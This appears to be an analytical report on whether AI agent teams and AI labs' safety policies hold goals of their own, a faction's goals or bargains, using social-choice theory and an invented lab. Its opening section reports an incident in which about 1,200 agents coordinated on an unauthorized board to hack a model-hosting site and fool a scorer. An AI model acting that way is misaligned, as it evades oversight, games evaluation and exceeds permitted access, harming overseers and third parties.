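# Whether multi-agent AI systems and AI labs' safety policies have goals of their own or only those of a winning faction

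## What it means to say that a group has a goal

Goal attribution means inferring what a system is trying to achieve from behaviour, structure or records. People do this with one another all the time, and almost as freely with groups, as when they say that a firm wants higher profits or that a central bank thinks interest rates should stay low. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such claims mean when they are about a group. The question has recently become practical in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies run large teams of AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) and publish policies on how they will keep their own products safe. A newspaper reader in 2026 might see both "The agents wanted to fool the scorer" and "The lab's safety policy aims to keep dangerous models off the market".

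Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in July 2026 in which agents run by OpenAI used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, put the number of agents at about 1,200 and reported a joint effort, lasting days, to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats. If every one of those agents had that aim, the group plainly had it too. It is less clear whether the group had it if forty agents did and the others followed the posts on the board, or if no agent had it at the start and it arose from the messages on the board.

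If an AI lab's safety policy is said to have a goal, that goal must belong to the lab or to some of the people who wrote and approved the policy, or be a compromise among them, because a document can't rank outcomes or act. Those people may have wanted quite different things from the policy.

One common response to claims that groups have goals or beliefs is that they are useful fictions and, strictly speaking, false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Intentionality* illustrates this view with the beliefs of the Federal Reserve. Another response is that such claims are shorthand for claims about individuals. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Microsoft's intention to increase profits, which one might take to be an intention of its managers, board members or shareholders. But these people can disagree, and the shorthand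 leaves open whose intention is meant. Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, rejected both responses and argued that certain groups are literally agents.

### Agents, goals and the parts of a group

A shallow definition of agency is enough to begin with. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an entity an agent if it interacts with its environment and it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A goal is a summary of what the entity is trying to achieve. For example, a driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crosswalk infers that the person means to cross, which is quicker than working out how their legs are moving. The definition covers organisations, governments and AI systems as well as people. It also makes agency depend on context, so a robot may count as an agent while it operates and as a piece of metal when its owner scraps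 it.

Social scientists usually represent a goal as a ranking of outcomes, where A > B means that the entity prefers A to B. We can use a full ranking to predict what the entity will do in a given situation, except where outcomes tie, and we can infer the ranking if we observe enough of its actions. Korinek and Balwit warn that this can fail even for a single person, who weighs conflicting values and may behave in a way that no single ranking fits. The problem is more serious for a group, because the conflicting values may belong to different people.

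List's definition is stricter. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the second in light of the first. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. These conditions don't require a brain. List suggests that we can regard organised groups as artificial intelligences that run on social instead of electronic hardware, which is a good reason to examine companies and teams of AI agents together.

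Multi-agent AI systems and AI labs' safety policies are both composite systems, meaning that an observer can also describe their parts, called sub-agents, as pursuing goals. *Hierarchical Agency*, a written dialogue between the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and the AI model Claude, focuses on cases where it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. A crowd in a shopping mall contains agents but, as far as anyone can tell, is not itself an agent. Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes groups that are agents from groups that are not.

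The word "agent" does not always show which parts of a system are sub-agents. A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents, often copies of one model, that act in a shared task or environment. Boer and Sileno recount in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that in the older research tradition, each agent had its own loop of perception and action, and none had knowledge of the whole system. In many current products, the agents have little autonomy, and a central program directs the work. That program is often itself an agent, called the orchestrator, which divides a task and assigns the pieces. A component that only completes the piece it is assigned may be a sub-agent in name only.

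In this report, a lab is a company that develops advanced AI models, and its safety policy is the set of rules it publishes on which dangers it tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides.

### The intentional stance

The account so far depends on the word "useful", to which the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a definite sense. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. A player taking the physical stance would trace electrical energy through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. A player taking the design stance would follow the program, but the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the machine has the goals and information proper to chess and asks which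 move would be most rational.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method for predicting an object's behaviour. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to desire, and then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The predictions are seldom exact, but they can still rule out most possibilities. In a typical chess position, for example, a great many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. On Dennett's account, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

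This looks too generous. Dennett himself gives the example of a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but the description doesn't help an observer predict anything new, because the observer chose the belief and the desire to fit what the lectern was already known to do. Claims about groups fail in the same way surprisingly often. Explaining that a lab shelved a model because it "wanted to shelve it" doesn't help predict what the lab will do with the next model.

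A second worry is that agency might exist only for limited observers, since a sufficiently clever physicist could do without the intentional stance. Dennett replies that the physicist would miss something real. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares could have used any of countless finger movements, or another broker could have placed the order, and the market would have gone on just the same. A physicist who saw only the particular movements would not see that they were interchangeable. Attributing a goal to a system likewise adds something to a record of events, because it implies that the system would have reached the same end by another route if someone had blocked the first.

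Dennett also argues that speech often forces people to state desires more exact than any they had, as if a waiter asked a diner who had ordered baked beans how many he wanted. Someone who keeps their word then gains an interest in satisfying the desire exactly as stated. A committee that must put a threshold into a policy is in much the same position. The number it chooses may not match what anyone wanted beforehand, but it may still guide what the lab does afterwards.

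List treats predictability as good evidence that a system meets the three conditions for agency, but not as the same thing as meeting them. This distinction matters less in practice than in metaphysics, because the evidence is the same whether predictability is all there is to agency or only a sign of it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt Dennett's test for collections of AI systems, and other researchers have given the test mathematical forms. Hammond, Chan and colleagues use the termite colony as their model case. It is unhelpful to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour very well. In 2025 they knew of no comparable case among advanced AI agents.

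A group can pass this test, however, without having a goal of its own. If a single director controls everything a company does, the company will be highly predictable from the intentional stance because the director is. Predicting the group's behavior successfully shows that somebody's or something's goals are guiding it, but not whose goals they are.

### Four readings of one decision

An invented lab will serve as an example from here on. It has finished a model and must release it, delay it or shelve it. Three groups have a say:

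| Group | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product | release > delay > shelve | Sales come from release, and late sales are better than none |
| Safety | delay > shelve > release | Delay gives time to test and repair the model; failing that, it should stay inside |
| Research | shelve > release > delay | Shelving frees staff and computers for the next model at once; delay ties them up in repairs |

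If an AI lab delays a model and its spokesman says the lab wants to be sure the model is safe, his statement could mean at least four things.

On the unified view, an organised group can have goals of its own. The lab's rules, job descriptions and habits give it a standing commitment to test before release, and the three groups carried out that commitment regardless of what they would have preferred. The lab is therefore a group agent, meaning that it forms judgments and goals and acts on them consistently.

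On the faction view, a group's goals are only those of its winning faction, the members whose aims determine what the group does, regardless of what the others want. If a lab delays releasing a model, for example, this view might explain that delay was the safety group's first choice and that it got its way, perhaps because no model ships without its signature. Saying that "the lab" wanted the delay would then mean only that the safety group wanted it.

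On the bargain view, the goal is a settlement in which each party keeps some influence. The lab's settlement gave the safety group its delay, the product group a firm end date for that delay, and the research group extra computing time for accepting its least favourite option, though nobody in the lab wanted exactly this package.

The delay may also be a by-product of procedure that nobody's goal explains. Suppose the three groups settle the matter by two majority votes, first shelving against release and then the winner against delay. Safety and research vote for shelving over release, and then product and safety vote for delay over shelving. With the same preferences, the lab would have shelved the model if the first vote had been release against delay, and released it if the first vote had been delay against shelving. If someone chose the order to get this result, that person alone is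 the winning faction. If the order came from an old meeting template, everybody in the room behaved sensibly but the spokesman's sentence is still false.

One delay cannot tell these readings apart. They differ over what the lab would do if something changed.

| Reading | One group's preferences change | New leaders arrive | Delay becomes costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal | Little or no effect | Conduct continues, with slow drift at most | The lab looks for cheaper ways to make the model safe |
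| Winning faction | No effect, unless the group is the winner; then the lab follows it | A sharp turn if the winners lose their power, otherwise none | The lab holds out while others pay and gives way when the winners pay |
| Bargain | A modest shift toward what that group now wants | The groups renegotiate, and each keeps what its leverage can protect | A partial retreat: a shorter delay, an exemption, compensation |
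| By-product | Anything from no effect to a reversal | No effect while the procedure stands | Nobody defends the delay or seeks a substitute for it |

The by-product row implies that the effect of a change in one group's preferences depends on where the change falls in the procedure, and that the group's general standing in the lab doesn't predict it. Under the first order of voting, the product group could come to rank delay above release without changing the result. If instead the research group came to prefer release to shelving, with delay still last, release would win both votes.

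None of these tests is conclusive. On the unified view, the goal survives a change in any one member, but members still matter, since a lab whose entire staff stopped caring about safety would probably stop testing models. If new leaders rewrite the rules along with the priorities, an abrupt change fits every reading. A single person may also drop a goal that demands too much sacrifice, so a lab that does the same could still be a single agent. A better sign is whether the lab gives way at a similar level of sacrifice in similar cases, or at a level that depends on who has to make the sacrifice. List points out that a group agent can contain even deep and lasting power struggles among its members, as long as we can't explain the group's overall behavior without treating it as an agent.

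Sometimes there may be no answer to what a group's goal is. Dennett allows that two rival interpretations of one person can be about equally good and better than any others, and that no further fact then decides between them. A lab that has faced only two or three hard release decisions could easily be open to two such interpretations.

### What depends on the answer

An outsider who wants the lab to test its models for longer has to know whom to persuade. If the lab has its own commitment, an appeal to its published standards may work, whoever receives it. If a faction governs, appealing to anyone outside that faction is useless. If the policy is a bargain, the outsider does better to strengthen a group that already wants longer tests, or to offer the others something in return. If the delay came from the order of two votes, the outsider needs to change the agenda. Forecasts also depend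 on which account is right, since the resignation of the head of the safety group matters little if the lab has its own commitment but is close to decisive if a faction governs.

Responsibility for harm caused by a group is harder to assign. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no one bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the harm. If a group can have aims and failings of its own, the company itself can be held responsible for the rest. According to List, individuals are responsible only to the extent that they enacted the decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that made it. On the faction view, most of the blame goes to the winners, while on the by-product reading it falls mainly on whoever designed the procedure,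 if anyone did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lawsuits against organisations such as tobacco companies seem to presuppose that organisations literally have intentions, which those who call group goals a fiction need to explain.

For AI systems, the most pressing issue is testing. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for building and testing their systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact with one another. Testing single agents would be enough if a winning faction always governed and the testers knew which agents belonged to it. If the agents bargained instead, the testers would also need to know how much leverage each one has. In the remaining cases, testing every agent individually could still miss the problem. Hammond and colleagues imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network that together shift the political views of the whole user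 population. Each bot is programmed only to raise engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, so inspecting the bots one at a time would reveal no political aims.

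## The view that an organised group has goals of its own

There is little reason to say that a group has goals of its own if it only ever wants what some of its members want. The best evidence for the unified view therefore comes from groups that reach a position none of their members holds. Such cases are easy to construct, even when every member is reasonable and the procedure contains no mistake.

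### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three reviewers at the invented lab decide whether to release its finished model. Under the lab's policy, they must hold the release if the model can help someone cause serious harm, the present safeguards are too weak to prevent this, and no product already on sale offers the same help. If any of these conditions is false, they must let the release go ahead. The reviewers answer as follows.

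| | Could it help cause serious harm? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Is the help unavailable elsewhere? | Hold the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer reasons correctly. Reviewer A thinks that the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, but also that anyone who wants such help can already buy it elsewhere, so under the policy A would release the model. B and C reach the same conclusion for different reasons. If the lab asks the reviewers whether to hold the release, they vote three to nothing against holding it. If it asks them about each condition and then applies the policy to the majority's answers, it has to hold the release, because a majority of two to one thinks each condition is met. No faction wanted this result,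 since all three reviewers would have released the model.

The philosophers List and Pettit give an example with the same structure in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002). Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, perhaps a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice, although each point has a majority. List and Pettit credit legal scholars with noticing the problem first, in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges out of three may accept each point while only one accepts both. The defendant then loses if the court counts votes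 on the points, but wins if it counts votes on the verdict.

List and Pettit call a group's method conclusion-driven when the group votes on the verdict, and premise-driven when it votes on the points that the verdict depends on and derives the verdict from those votes. The general problem, which they call the discursive dilemma, is that a group can't always both respond to its members' opinions on every question and keep its own opinions consistent.

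The dilemma doesn't require an unusual combination of opinions. Each of the three reviewers can answer the three questions in eight ways, which makes 512 combinations. The premise-driven method leads the lab to hold the release in 64 of these. A majority of the reviewers would personally hold it in only 22 of those 64, and nobody would in 6. Real reviewers look at the same evidence and agree more often than people answering at random, so these counts don't measure how often a real committee faces the dilemma.

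### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid the dilemma. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a very broad kind does. They consider a group of two or more people who accept or reject a set of connected propositions. The set contains at least two simple propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its denial), consistent (the person never accepts both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts any proposition in the set that follows from the ones already accepted). A rule takes everybody's judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit ask whether a rule could always return complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments while meeting three conditions:

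- Universal domain. The rule works for every combination of judgments that members could hold, provided each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity. If two members exchange opinions, the group's judgments stay the same, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

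Majority voting on each proposition meets all three conditions, and so do rules that require two thirds or unanimity. The theorem is that no rule can meet all three and also guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

In the proof, anonymity and systematicity together require the group to give the same verdict on any two propositions with equally many supporters. Suppose that one person accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because "P and Q" follows from P and Q. If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q" to be complete, and then it must accept P, which it has just rejected. For a larger odd group, we can add members in pairs, one who accepts both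 P and Q and one who accepts neither, and each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. In a group with an even number of members, "P and Q" and its denial can have equal support, and the group must then accept both or neither.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares this theorem with older results about combining preferences, the best known of which is Kenneth Arrow's.

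Most people who want to resist the theorem will want to drop systematicity, which List and Pettit call a demanding condition. A group that meets it cannot treat its reasons differently from its conclusions, so it works more like an opinion poll than like a person thinking. Someone who reasons well does treat them differently, because they let their opinion about the evidence settle their opinion about what to do.

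### How groups escape

List and Pettit consider what happens when a group drops each of the conditions. Dropping different conditions favours different views of whose goals the group has.

The members of some groups can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If such a group has an odd number of members, majority voting gives consistent results, and the group's judgments are exactly those of the person in the middle. This escape drops universal domain, since the rule works only for groups that can be arranged this way. It does not support the unified view, because one member always agrees with the group about everything.

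A group may also give up anonymity and let one person, or a few, decide. List and Pettit think many companies do this implicitly, by giving the directors authority to keep the company's positions consistent, though the shareholders can revolt. If the chief executive's opinions become the lab's, the lab will be as consistent as the chief executive is, and the faction view describes it well.

The premise-driven method gives up systematicity. The group treats some propositions as premises, votes on them, and accepts whatever follows, even if most or all members reject it. If the premises are logically independent, the group will never contradict itself. In the lab's case, this leads to "hold". The group reaches a conclusion that nobody shares even though all members have equal power, which is why this is the escape that supports the unified view.

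Another option is to require more than a simple majority and accept that the group will have no judgment on some propositions. List proved that a group stays consistent if every judgment needs the support of more than (k−1)/k of the members, where k is the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its denial as one. The lab's three reviewers face four propositions, the three conditions and the decision to hold, so each judgment needs more than three quarters of the reviewers, which means all three. They agree unanimously only that the lab shouldn't hold the release, so the lab would release the model without a collective opinion on whether it is dangerous. List and Pettit doubt that many groups could get much done this way. They think even less of the remaining options, in which the group contradicts itself or refuses to accept what follows from its own judgments, because such judgments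 could hardly guide what it does.

In practice, a group's premises are often decisions it made months earlier. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose a third of the members want both promises and accept the spending cuts needed to pay for them. Another third want only the lower taxes, the rest want only the extra defence spending, and neither of these two groups sees any need for cuts elsewhere. Each promise then passes with two thirds of the vote, but two thirds oppose the spending cuts. If the party has to balance its budget, it must either accept cuts that most members reject or take back a promise that most members support. If the party stands by its promises, they are a better guide to what it will do than a poll of its members about the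 cuts.

### From a judgment to a goal

So far, the lab has only reached a judgment. The vote fits the unified view and the by-product reading equally well, where the by-product reading is that the procedure yields a result nobody's goal explains. If the reviewers announce "hold" and nobody acts on it, the by-product reading is the better one. For the lab to have a goal, people in it must act on the judgment, look for another way when something blocks the first, and make their later decisions consistent with it. An organisation can ensure that they do this, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

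The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s and 1980s that a company has intentions of its own, which come from its corporate internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and whose approval a decision needs, and a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. The rules depend partly on how people reached the decision and partly on whether it fits the company's established policies. When a decision passes both tests, we can describe the same event as some executives raising their hands or as the company joining a cartel. The executives may each have voted to please the chairman, while the company joined to keep prices up, because its reports and policies support that reason.

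French's structure identifies which acts are the lab's. If a manager ignores the reviewers and puts the model on sale overnight, the manager has acted, but the lab hasn't, unless the people with authority later approve. If engineers strengthen the safeguards, the sales team rewrites its forecasts and the reviewers schedule another review, they are carrying out the lab's decision, whatever they think of it. A weakness of the account is that almost every company has such a structure, including those where the owner decides everything and the board signs. An organisation chart can show that an act is the company's without settling whether the company's reasons are only the owner's.

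In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit says that evidence of agency can come from how something deals with its surroundings or from how it deals with other agents. Both may count for a human being, but he argues that only how a group deals with other agents can settle the matter in practice, and that the groups we recognise as agents are those that can make contracts and commitments with others. This test is more social than Dennett's, for which predicting the group's behaviour would be enough.

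Suppose the lab promised a government in March that it would hold back any model that met its three conditions. In June the government learns that the lab has released a model even though its own reviewers found, by majority vote, that all three conditions applied. On Pettit's account, what matters is whether the government can complain to a group that can admit the breach and put it right, or else show that it kept its word. Passers-by in a street can't do this, and a lab that voted separately on every question couldn't do it reliably. It would go on accepting the conditions and rejecting what follows from them, so the government could never tell what the promise committed the lab to. List and Pettit similarly write that groups have to answer to their own members and to outsiders, and that this gives them a reason to judge by general principles.

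Pettit (2023) breaks group agency into five elements. The group has to pursue its purposes flexibly, and its members have to go along with it. They also have to authorise a voice for the group, an idea with roots in Thomas Hobbes. The group has to construct that voice because of the discursive dilemma, in which a spokesman who simply reported the majority's answer to each question would sooner or later contradict himself. Finally, the group has to be able to make commitments.

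A single owner can also keep a company's promises, so Pettit's test is better for telling an agent from a crowd than for deciding whether a group's goals are its own or a winning faction's. The test is more informative when keeping the promise is unpopular inside the group. If every reviewer would now prefer to release a model, but the lab holds it back because it promised to, the decision can't be attributed to a winning faction among the reviewers.

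It is less clear how such a group could come into existence. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points to a puzzle in Pettit's theory that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Only an agent seems able to undertake something, so the group would apparently have to be an agent already. One answer is that the individuals can begin separately. Somebody drafts rules, the others each decide to follow them, and after a while the group has a record that it can be consistent or inconsistent with. This avoids the circularity but gives a large role to whoever drafted the rules.

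### The parallel with AI

This view doesn't require a group's members to be human. List argues that group agency and artificial intelligence are parallel because in both, something other than an individual human pursues goals and affects the social world. He compares Dennett's intentional stance with Alan Turing's test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its written answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Dennett and Turing both judge a system by what it does. List suggests that there could be easier versions of the test, such as checking whether a self-driving car handles difficult traffic as a human-driven car does.

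List separates agency from moral agency, which is more demanding. A company or a robot can pursue goals without being able to reason about what it ought to do. For AI systems that make high-stakes decisions, he therefore wants regulators to require either that engineers build them to act as moral agents or that some person or organisation accepts liability. He also allows that some systems, such as a robotic floor cleaner, may be better described as advanced tools than as agents.

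Most of his examples are single machines, and he notes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have paid more attention to how the agents interact than to whether the whole system becomes an agent. But the theorem applies directly to a team of AI agents, as long as each agent accepts or rejects the propositions consistently. Suppose an orchestrator asks three agents whether the three conditions apply, takes the majority's answer to each, and follows the policy. This is a premise-driven method, and it can lead the team to a conclusion that all three agents would reject. If the orchestrator instead reads their reports and does what it thinks best, the team gives up anonymity, and the conclusion is the orchestrator's. A customer who sees only the final answer couldn't tell which method the team used.

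If a team consists of copies of one model that have the same information and give the same answers, majority voting never leads to a contradiction, and the team's opinion is also each copy's opinion. The team will be very predictable, but only because each copy is. The team's opinion can differ from a copy's only if the copies come to differ from one another, perhaps because they have read different files or have different instructions.

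### Objections

The unified view can accept that the lab's decision to hold the release follows from the reviewers' nine answers and the procedure. Someone suspicious of group minds may conclude from this that the lab itself contributes nothing. But the example rules out a simpler claim, that the lab's opinion on a question depends only on its members' opinions on that question. If all three reviewers had rejected all three conditions, they would still have unanimously opposed holding the release, but the lab would have released the model. To predict the lab's decision, one has to know its procedure and how the reviewers answered questions they may not have cared about much.

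The individualist can ask why the reviewers would answer honestly. Reviewer A wants the model released and expects the vote to block it. If A lies and says the safeguards are strong enough, that condition fails by two votes to one and the lab releases the model. B or C could do the same on a condition they accept, so any one of the three can secure the release they all want with one false answer. If one does, the lab does what its members want, and their private aims explain its behaviour better than any aim of the lab's. The procedure produces a group opinion that differs from every member's only if the members answer honestly.

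I think this objection seriously weakens the unified view, since it shows that having a premise-driven procedure on paper is not enough. It doesn't show that no group has goals of its own. A reviewer may care more about giving a true answer than about the release, or may have to defend the answer later with test results. The lab can also give each condition to a separate team that doesn't know what the others have found, so that nobody can tell which answer would change the outcome. The unified view thus depends on whether members answer the question in front of them or work backwards from the result they want, which is an empirical question.

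Those who regard group minds as useful fictions can accept all of this and still say that the lab doesn't literally want anything. List replies that we can't make sense of how some organised groups behave without describing them as agents, and that when we can't explain something without giving it a property, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. Economists treat firms as rational actors, and some theorists of international relations treat states the same way, for example when they describe the Cold War as a game between two players. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a selfish, rational agent better than any human does. He doesn't extend the argument to every group that acts together. Workers on strike produce a joint effect, and may share an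 intention, but we can explain a strike by talking about the individual workers.

Both steps are open to dispute. Against the second, engineers can hardly do without treating water as a continuous substance, although it consists of molecules, so something that is hard to do without is not always real. Against the first, one can explain the vote of three reviewers without mentioning the lab's goals. All 64 combinations of answers that lead the lab to hold the release share a majority for each condition, which isn't a goal. The lab's goal helps explain its behaviour when it accounts for a longer stretch of it, such as the repairs that follow, the second review, and similar treatment of the next model by different staff. List's argument is therefore much stronger for a company with a long record than for a committee that has met once. Pettit replies to the fiction theorist that group agents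 are not fronts for individuals, since they make and keep commitments in their own right. This is persuasive to the extent that being an agent consists in what one can do, and less so for anyone who thinks that wanting something requires an inner life.

Whoever chose the procedure may also seem to have chosen the result. If the lab's head of policy knew in advance how the reviewers would answer, she could get a release by asking for one vote on the release, or a delay by asking for a separate vote on each of the three conditions. She could also get a release without changing the method, by combining the first two conditions into one question, whether the model could cause serious harm despite its present safeguards. Only Reviewer A would answer yes, so the combined condition would fail by two votes to one and the lab would release the model. The policy would mean the same as before, and no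 reviewer would have changed their mind.

List and Pettit concede that no propositions are inherently the ones to vote on. One person may start from a proposition that another treats as a conclusion, and reason backwards from it. For example, someone convinced that the model is fit for release might conclude that one of the conditions must be false. The group has to decide where to start, and the only logical requirement is that its premises be independent of one another.

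The strength of this objection depends largely on what the policy head knew. If she wrote the three questions after hearing the reviewers' opinions, the decision was hers, and she is the winning faction even if she never voted. If she wrote them two years earlier, for models not yet built, she may have wanted the lab to be careful, but she can't have wanted it to hold this particular release. Her aims then explain why the lab asks these questions, but not how it answers them. Between these cases are people who didn't know the answers but could guess them, or who noticed which decisions the rules tended to produce and left the rules alone because those decisions suited them. A company's founders usually know little about the decisions their rules will produce. A developer who runs a team of AI agents a thousand times before selling it, and rewrites the instructions whenever the results disappoint,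 knows much more, so it is harder to say that the goals the team ends up with are its own.

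## The view that a group's goals are those of whoever won

In *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition), the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a multitude of people with separate wills becomes one person when a single representative acts for it with the consent of every member. The unity lies in the representative, since the people remain many. They create it by a covenant, quoted in the seminar handout *Authorization*, in which each person gives up the right of governing himself to "this man, or to this assembly of men", on condition that the others do the same. They then submit their wills and judgments to the representative's, and each counts as an author of whatever the representative does.

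Suppose the invented lab has given its head of safety final authority over releases, and everyone there has accepted this. She delays the model. On Hobbes's account, the lab delayed it, because she chose to and the others had agreed to let her choose. The product group wanted a release and can't disown the delay, but only her reasons explain what it was for.

Pettit thinks this is a poor sort of group agency. Townsend reports that Pettit and List call it "redundant realism", because anything that follows from recognising such an agent can already be stated in terms of individuals. Someone who holds the faction view can accept this criticism. If a full account of the head of safety and the people who obey her leaves nothing out, the lab had no goal besides hers.

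That account would have to explain why the others obey. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes the management writer Chester Barnard, who held in 1938 that good executives don't issue orders that people cannot or will not follow. If the head of safety wants a year's delay but orders three months because her engineers would ignore anything longer, the engineers have shaped the result without being in charge. Hobbes also allowed the representative to be an assembly in which the majority speaks for everyone, but this works only if the majority has a single position.

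### The firm as a political coalition

Economists have often treated a firm as a single decision-maker that wants profit. The organisation theorist James March argued in *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962) that an executive is a political broker who can't end the conflict inside a firm by paying everyone to adopt one overriding goal. Richard Cyert and March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), as quoted by Gibbons, that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". They reasoned that organisations are full of unresolved conflict, so a theory that assumes consistent goals will describe their decisions badly.

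According to Cyert and March, firms with inconsistent goals still function because they attend to those goals one at a time. A firm may keep its factory running steadily for a while, then disrupt production to satisfy customers, without anyone having to decide which matters more. The lab might likewise spend the spring on tests and the autumn on sales, so an observer in May would attribute a different goal to it than an observer in October would.

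Coalitions also have to keep their members' support. Cyert and March describe the side payments that members receive for it, which include money, personal treatment, authority and, above all, commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. Because the promise changes what the school does, it also changes how much there is to share. On this account, a sentence in a lab's safety policy may be there because it won somebody's support.

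A faction can also win through what it tells the others. Cyert and March expected departments to slant their reports when this could influence a decision, and readers to allow for the slant. If only the safety group understands the test results, it may get the delay it wants without any formal power.

This work supports the faction view's claim that the firm has no goal of its own. It gives less support to the claim that the firm pursues one faction's goals instead, because partners who receive policy commitments keep some influence, as the bargain view holds. Gibbons finds the coalitional account very helpful for interpreting case studies, but says economists have hardly begun to model it formally, let alone test it.

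In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison compared three models for explaining the Cuban missile crisis. The Rational Actor model treats a government as one agent choosing the best means to its ends. The Organizational Process model treats a government's actions as the output of agencies following their routines. For example, although the Soviet operation was meant to be secret, crews laid out their launch sites in Cuba much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. The Bureaucratic Politics model explains decisions by struggles among officials with different posts and interests, such as the American advisers who disagreed over whether to bomb the sites or blockade the island.

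The faction view best fits Allison's Bureaucratic Politics model, though he allowed that a struggle among players may end in something none of them intended. His Organizational Process model is closer to the by-product reading. In the blog post *The Compounding Autonomy*, ymdarake argues that designers of AI agent teams usually assume the Rational Actor model, with an orchestrator that hands out work to compliant subordinates.

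### The majority cycle

The lab's three groups show why a majority may have no consistent ranking. From most to least preferred, product ranks the options release, delay, shelve; safety ranks them delay, shelve, release; and research ranks them shelve, release, delay. If the groups vote on the options two at a time, each option loses to one of the others.

| Vote | For the winner | Against | Winner |
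|---|---|---|---|
| Release or delay | product, research | safety | release |
| Delay or shelve | product, safety | research | delay |
| Shelve or release | safety, research | product | shelve |

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the majority has no favourite option even though each voter does. Whatever the lab does, two of the three groups would rather it did something else. Without ties, three groups can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle, though real groups don't rank options at random.

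With a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If the groups vote honestly, the option left out of the first vote always wins, because that vote eliminates the one option that could beat it. A chair who wants a release therefore starts with a vote between delay and shelving.

The others may anticipate this. Suppose the lab first votes between shelving and release, then between the winner and delay. If everyone votes honestly, delay wins, which is the worst result for the research group. The research group does better to vote for release in the first round, even though it prefers shelving, because release then beats delay. But the chair can adapt too. If she wants delay and expects the groups to look ahead, she holds the vote between release and delay first, then puts the winner against shelving. Release would lose to shelving in the final vote, so the product group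 has to vote for delay in the first round to avoid shelving, the result it likes least.

Michael Levine and Charles Plott arranged the order of votes in a real flying club that had to choose which planes to buy, and the club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott preferred. Dourado, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a blog post about the same body of theory, cites their article as evidence that people can manipulate democracy through the agenda. In such cases the faction view is right, and the winning faction may be only the person who sets the agenda. But that person needs a fairly good idea of how the others will vote.

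### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure for combining rankings could avoid these problems. The modern version of his theorem has five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain. The procedure works whatever rankings the members hold.
- Social ordering. The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto. If every member ranks one option above another, so does the group.
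- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship. There is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that when a finite group chooses among more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

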